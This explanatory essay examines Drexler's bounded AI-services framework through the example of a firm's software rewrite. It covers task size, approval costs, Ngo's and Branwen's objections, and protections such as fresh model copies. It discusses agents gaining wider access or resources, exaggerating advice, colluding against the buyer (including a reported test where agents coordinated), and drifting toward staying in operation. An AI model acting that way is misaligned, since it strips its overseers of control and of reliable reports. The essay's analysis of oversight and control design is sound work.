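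A larger task by definition takes more time and resources, in this case fifty times as much. It can still have limits, because software can cut an agent off at $500 as easily as at $10. But the firm can lose more before the cut-off, since an agent that misunderstands the rewrite can waste all $500, compared with the $10 wasted by one that misunderstands a fix.

Larger tasks also usually give an agent more authority, because they involve more systems. If the booking program connects to ten other systems and a typical fix involves two of them, the agent doing the fix can combine only one pair. The agent doing the rewrite has access to all ten, so it can combine any of 45 pairs. One of those pairs might be the customer database and outgoing email, which together would let an agent send customers' details to a stranger. With separate fixes, the firm can make sure that no task has access to both.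 But if it gives every fix the same login to save trouble, each one-hour task has as much authority as the rewrite.

An agent can also do harm without exceeding its permissions, so Drexler includes permissible side effects among the bounds of an ordinary development task. Side effects can build up across small tasks too. If each fix slows the program's pages by a fiftieth of a second, no reviewer will notice, but after fifty fixes customers wait a second longer.

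Even with all ten systems on the list, the rewrite limits the agent's authority and ends when the old tests pass. Both limits loosen when the buyer also lets the agent choose what to do, which can happen in a task of any size. For example, the firm could tell an agent to spend one hour and $10 on whatever would most increase bookings. That task is tiny, but the instruction doesn't specify whether the agent may cut prices, email past customers or copy a competitor's photographs.

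### Why larger tasks may be more dangerous

Task size could still matter more than the number of tasks in practice, because larger tasks give buyers reasons to loosen the other limits and give agents more to gain from exceeding them.

One reason is that long tasks need more intermediate goals. An agent may find that it can finish sooner if it first gets a faster computer or wider access. If this takes c hours and then saves a share g of the remaining T hours of work, the net saving is:

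$$\text{hours saved} = gT - c$$

For a step that takes two hours and saves 10% of the remaining time, the result depends entirely on how much work is left:

| Work left | Net hours saved |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | −1.9 |
| 20 hours | 0 |
| 50 hours | 3 |
| 10,000 hours | 998 |
| No end | No upper limit |

Drexler's claim that agents with bounded tasks gain nothing from acquiring resources is therefore clearly right for the one-hour fix, but less so for the fifty-hour rewrite or the translation of 10,000 pages. A stopping point still puts a ceiling on the incentive, since no step can save more than fifty hours of a fifty-hour job. Without one, a lasting advantage outweighs any fixed cost. (The formula assumes that the agent weighs costs and benefits in this way, which present models may not do consistently.)

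Another reason is that approving each step takes too long. Say an agent takes thirty actions for every hour of human-equivalent work, and a programmer needs twenty seconds to approve each one. Fifty hours of work then require 1,500 approvals. These take over eight hours, and the programmer's time costs about $833, which is more than the agent itself costs.

The fifty fixes need just as many approvals as the rewrite, but they let the firm check results sooner if it skips those approvals. It can check each fix after an hour of work, while it would see the result of the rewrite only after fifty hours. If the agent has a 2% chance in any hour of doing something outside its authority, the chance that it does so at least once is 64% in both cases. A programmer who checks each fix can catch the problem before the next one starts. In the rewrite, the agent would work for an average of about 29 more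 hours after the first such step before anyone looked.

Large tasks are also harder to specify step by step, so buyers tend to state the outcome they want without saying how to achieve it. Drexler quotes an example from Nate Soares's *The Value Learning Problem*, in which somebody tells a superintelligent system to cure cancer without harming the patient. The instruction doesn't rule out stealing resources, building robotic laboratories at the expense of the natural world, or kidnapping people for experiments.

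Adding a deadline and a definite target wouldn't close this gap. Drexler's money-maximising agent has internet access, so it could bet on a price falling and then cause the fall by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid. A target of $1 million by Friday would give the agent a stopping point, but both methods would still work, and only a limit on its authority would exclude them.

Asking for a plan instead of an action may not be enough either. *Tools want to become agents* argues that the best plan uses the available resources most effectively and economically, and it counts the AI itself among those resources. A firm that asks only how to increase bookings could therefore get a sensible-looking plan whose first step is to let the agent set the prices.

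### Large projects as sets of bounded tasks

Drexler replies that nobody needs to give AI the search for a cancer cure as a single task. Biomedical research already consists of very different tasks, such as developing techniques, running experiments, choosing which projects to fund and treating patients. AI systems could take over much of this work piece by piece. Laws and institutional rules often require people to oversee the riskiest parts, so on this view oversight is part of the job, not a delay that AI should remove.

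The same reasoning applies to large projects. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler points out that no single person understands everything about a mission to the Moon, and no single agent controls it. Some teams propose plans, decision-makers choose among them, other teams carry out tasks with set scopes and budgets, and monitors report problems. AI systems could fill most of these roles while people choose among the plans.

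For the booking program, several agents might each propose a design for the rewrite, with its likely cost and risks, while others look for flaws. A programmer then picks a design. Different agents build the pieces, each with a deadline, a budget and access only to what its piece needs, and another group compares the new program with the old. The firm gets its fifty-hour rewrite without giving any agent authority over the whole project.

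Dividing work this way doesn't require weak or specialised AI. Drexler explains in *The Open Agency Model* that the division is between roles, and the same very capable model could fill any of them. The work of coordinating the pieces can also have limits, because choosing which system to use, allocating computing power and checking quality are all tasks that somebody can ask for, pay for and receive.

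A commenter on Drexler's essay guessed that running the extra agents would multiply the computing needed by 10 to 20. At the firm's price of $10 per hour of human-equivalent work, that would cost $100 to $200 an hour, at least as much as the programmer charges. At $1, it would cost $10 to $20. Cheaper AI work could therefore let buyers afford to keep large projects bounded, if they choose to spend their savings that way.

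Drexler also expects stronger optimisation to make bounded services safer. Slides for a January 2019 workshop, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, give resources and autonomy as the default goals of agents in the usual models of AI risk, and completing the task as the default goal of a service. A developer who improves a translation system for both quality and efficiency will tend to remove anything that doesn't help with translation. But this depends on resource use counting against the system. If the firm rewards only speed, a more capable agent will be better at finding the faster computer, and using it will help with the task.

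People also need honest options if they are to keep the choice of plan. Drexler separates advice that aims to produce good results from advice that aims to produce good results if the client follows it. Say one design for the booking program would be worth $1,000 to the firm, but the programmer has only a 40% chance of accepting it, while another would be worth $600 and has a 90% chance:

| | Chance of acceptance | Value if accepted | Expected value |
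|---|---|---|---|
| First design | 40% | $1,000 | $400 |
| Second design | 90% | $600 | $540 |

An agent that maximises the expected value would recommend the second design, or make the first sound less risky than it is. An agent that maximises only the value if accepted would recommend the first and gain nothing from exaggerating. The firm would want the agent with no reason to exaggerate, but Drexler concedes that the market may favour the persuasive one, because sellers earn more from advice that people like. Drexler also accepts that there is no clear boundary between safe services and unsafe agents.

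### Work that doesn't divide easily

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, discussed these ideas with Drexler before writing *Comments on CAIS* (comprehensive AI services) in 2019. Ngo broadly agrees that AI services could replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single system that can do nearly everything. The main objection is that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a single agent.

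Ngo gives writing the commentary as an example of work that is hard to divide. It required an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, formed through reading and conversation, which kept changing as Ngo wrote. One service could hardly understand the ideas and pass that understanding to another to write up. Ngo allows that advanced AI could have separate parts, but objects to requiring that people specify or even understand them, because systems that learn their own internal structure already tend to work better.

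Software probably divides more easily than philosophy, because programmers can write down much of a design. In the handoff model, splitting the rewrite into 14 tasks took about 20 attempts and cost $1,115. If every attempt also used an hour's worth of compute to read the overall design, that would add $200, or 18%. The ports of Bun and Copilot had an advantage because the old program was already a detailed written specification. OpenAI mostly gave each of its 4,000 mathematics problems to one agent, which is at least consistent with Ngo's view of work that depends on a single line of thought.

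The handoff model also gives Ngo's argument some support that Ngo didn't mention. Small tasks are attractive now partly because agents fail so often on long ones, and that reason weakens as agents improve. With a $20 handoff and compute at $10 per hour, the rewrite costs:

| Failure rate per hour | As fifty one-hour tasks | As one fifty-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $1,658 | $77,175 |
| 0.01 | $1,515 | $857 |
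| 0.001 | $1,502 | $547 |

At the highest failure rate, dividing the work saves the firm a lot of money and also keeps each task small. At the lowest failure rate, dividing it into one-hour tasks costs nearly three times as much as handing over the whole job, so the firm's only reason to do so would be to keep each task limited.

Cheaper handoffs would remove most of that penalty. If a handoff cost $2, the firm would pay $601 for fifty tasks and $528 for one at the lowest failure rate. But $2 buys only about a minute of the programmer's time, so agents would have to do most of the specifying and checking. The work would still be divided into small pieces, but without a person between them, the coordinating agent would in effect be responsible for the whole fifty-hour job.

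Ngo also objects that this coordinating agent, which combines other services to carry out arbitrary projects, needs broad knowledge of the world and has to follow its plans for as long as they take. If it has goals of its own, it can use all the other services to pursue them. Ngo guesses that Drexler would divide the coordinator into bounded services too, in which case they disagree mainly about how much that would reduce performance.

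Ngo also doubts that training will produce agents that stay within bounds. Many researchers expected to reach general AI by training agents in simulated worlds where they could act fairly freely, similar to how people and animals learn. An agent trained this way might bring broad goals to a narrow job. Ngo adds that if many services need the same abilities, one system that learns new tasks quickly will be more efficient than many specialised ones.

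Today's general-purpose language models support that last point, since the same model can fix bugs, translate manuals and plan a project, but they haven't settled the point about goals. Drexler argues that developers select models for how well they do tasks, not for how long they survive, so a model can reason about self-preservation without being built around it. That removes one reason to expect broad goals, but it doesn't rule out a model learning them by accident. Drexler still considers deceptive behaviour and exploiting flaws in instructions real risks.

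A useful test would be to give the same large jobs to a single agent and to a group of agents with separate roles, using the same model and budget, and compare the results and any breaches of authority. If the group did nearly as well, Ngo's objection would be much weaker for that kind of work.

### Why users may prefer agents

Even if bounded services can do the work, buyers might not want them. The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people want results, and that advice is usually only a substitute for them. A driver who asks for directions would rather be at the destination without having to drive.

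Branwen also uses Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the slowest part takes up more of the total time. If human oversight accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, better software can at most double the program's speed.

The same thing would happen at the booking firm. On a job where the agent works for six hours and the programmer spends two hours making decisions, removing the programmer would save 25% of the time. If the agent becomes ten times as fast, its part takes 36 minutes, and removing the programmer would save 77% of the new total, although the programmer is no slower than before.

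A person may also stop contributing anything. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. By around 2007, according to Branwen, players increasingly won because the human on the other side made a mistake, such as clicking on the wrong square. Ngo expects something similar in business, where a company has no reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on an AI's strategy. Whoever removes the executive might then give the AI an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and, by Ngo's account, considers it more relevant than other threats.

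Drexler doubts that competition will force people to hand strategic decisions to AI, because speed matters most in tactical decisions, such as guiding a missile or making a trade. Strategy usually allows time to think, and an AI that can make an excellent decision can also offer people a list of excellent options. People can also approve fast responses in advance, as they do in nuclear strategy. Senior decision-makers also have an obvious interest in keeping their authority.

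Usage so far gives some support to each side, since people still make most of the planning decisions but supervise less as tasks get longer. People may keep choosing the goals while agents take over nearly everything else. Or they may hand over planning too, if they keep it now mainly because agents aren't yet good at it.

Branwen's argument is aimed at tools that only give people information, so it doesn't necessarily apply to Drexler's services, which can act. A driverless car chooses its own speed and lane, but the trip still ends at an address the passenger chose. People who prefer agents to tools may therefore want fewer interruptions, which requires a clear task more than an open-ended one. Branwen's example of wanting a machine that keeps producing money, instead of advice about shares, is open-ended because no amount of money would finish the job.

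Drexler's work leaves the question of demand mostly open. In *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* (2026), Owen Cotton-Barratt, a sympathetic reader, lists the circumstances in which people would want agents anyway among the topics missing from that work. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says AI companies are already trying to make their models more agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow or even stop this, but expects the pressure for it to remain.

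### How small tasks can lose their limits together

Running more tasks leaves each task's limits in place as long as the tasks are separate. They stop being separate when they share a memory, a goal or a standing instruction, as in the nightly repair job.

In the calculation for intermediate goals, an agent with a one-hour fix loses 1.9 hours if it spends two hours getting wider access. But if it can keep that access for the next forty-nine fixes, the access benefits fifty hours of work and saves three hours overall, as in the rewrite. Shared memory lets the agent keep the access for later fixes. A shared goal, such as keeping errors low all year, would give it a reason to do so, because an agent that cares only about the current fix gains nothing from making later ones easier.

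Separate agents could also cooperate against the buyer. Drexler thinks developers can easily prevent this and sets out the conditions that help or hinder it:

| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|
| Few agents need to take part | Many agents need to take part |
| It works even if some refuse | It fails unless everyone joins |
| The agents have similar histories and aims | The agents differ, and some have opposing aims |
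| They meet repeatedly and see what the others do | They decide once and see little of what others do |
| They all know that these conditions hold | They lack common knowledge of their situation |

By this reasoning, growth in number should make collusion harder. If each agent independently has a 10% chance of refusing and reporting the others, the chance that nobody reports is 59% with five agents and only 0.5% with fifty. But if the agents are all copies of one model and respond identically, the chance stays at 90% however many there are. In the Bun port, for instance, Claude agents wrote and reviewed the code. Separate instructions made them look for different things, but they could still have had the same blind spots.

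METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents meant to work separately had coordinated during a test in July. Drexler's conditions protect a buyer only if developers enforce them, which includes blocking any channel that agents could use to exchange messages.

A collection of small tasks can also outgrow its limits without any agent planning it. Drexler expects AI services as a whole to drift towards acquiring resources and staying in operation, because people keep and expand the ones that provide value. He compares this to the tendencies of an economy and warns against treating it as the will of a single agent. If the booking firm always renews the agent that would be hardest to replace, it could end up depending on several that it can't easily switch off, and so lose some of its power to end the work even if no agent disobeys.

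A commenter on *The Open Agency Model* similarly worried that agents with separate roles would face strong pressure to get larger budgets, even if each one were mostly well behaved. For example, if the firm gives next month's money to the agents that reported the most fixes this month, it rewards them for finding more to fix. A fixed budget per fix, set by someone who doesn't rely on the agents' own counts, would remove most of that pressure.

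Drexler's main protection is to start each task with a fresh copy of the model that has no memory of earlier tasks and gets only the information it needs. The firm could apply this to its fixes by dropping the shared notes file, using separate logins and having a different company's model review the changes. The agents would have to rediscover some of what was in the notes. If that added six minutes of human-equivalent work to each fix, fifty fixes would cost an extra $50.
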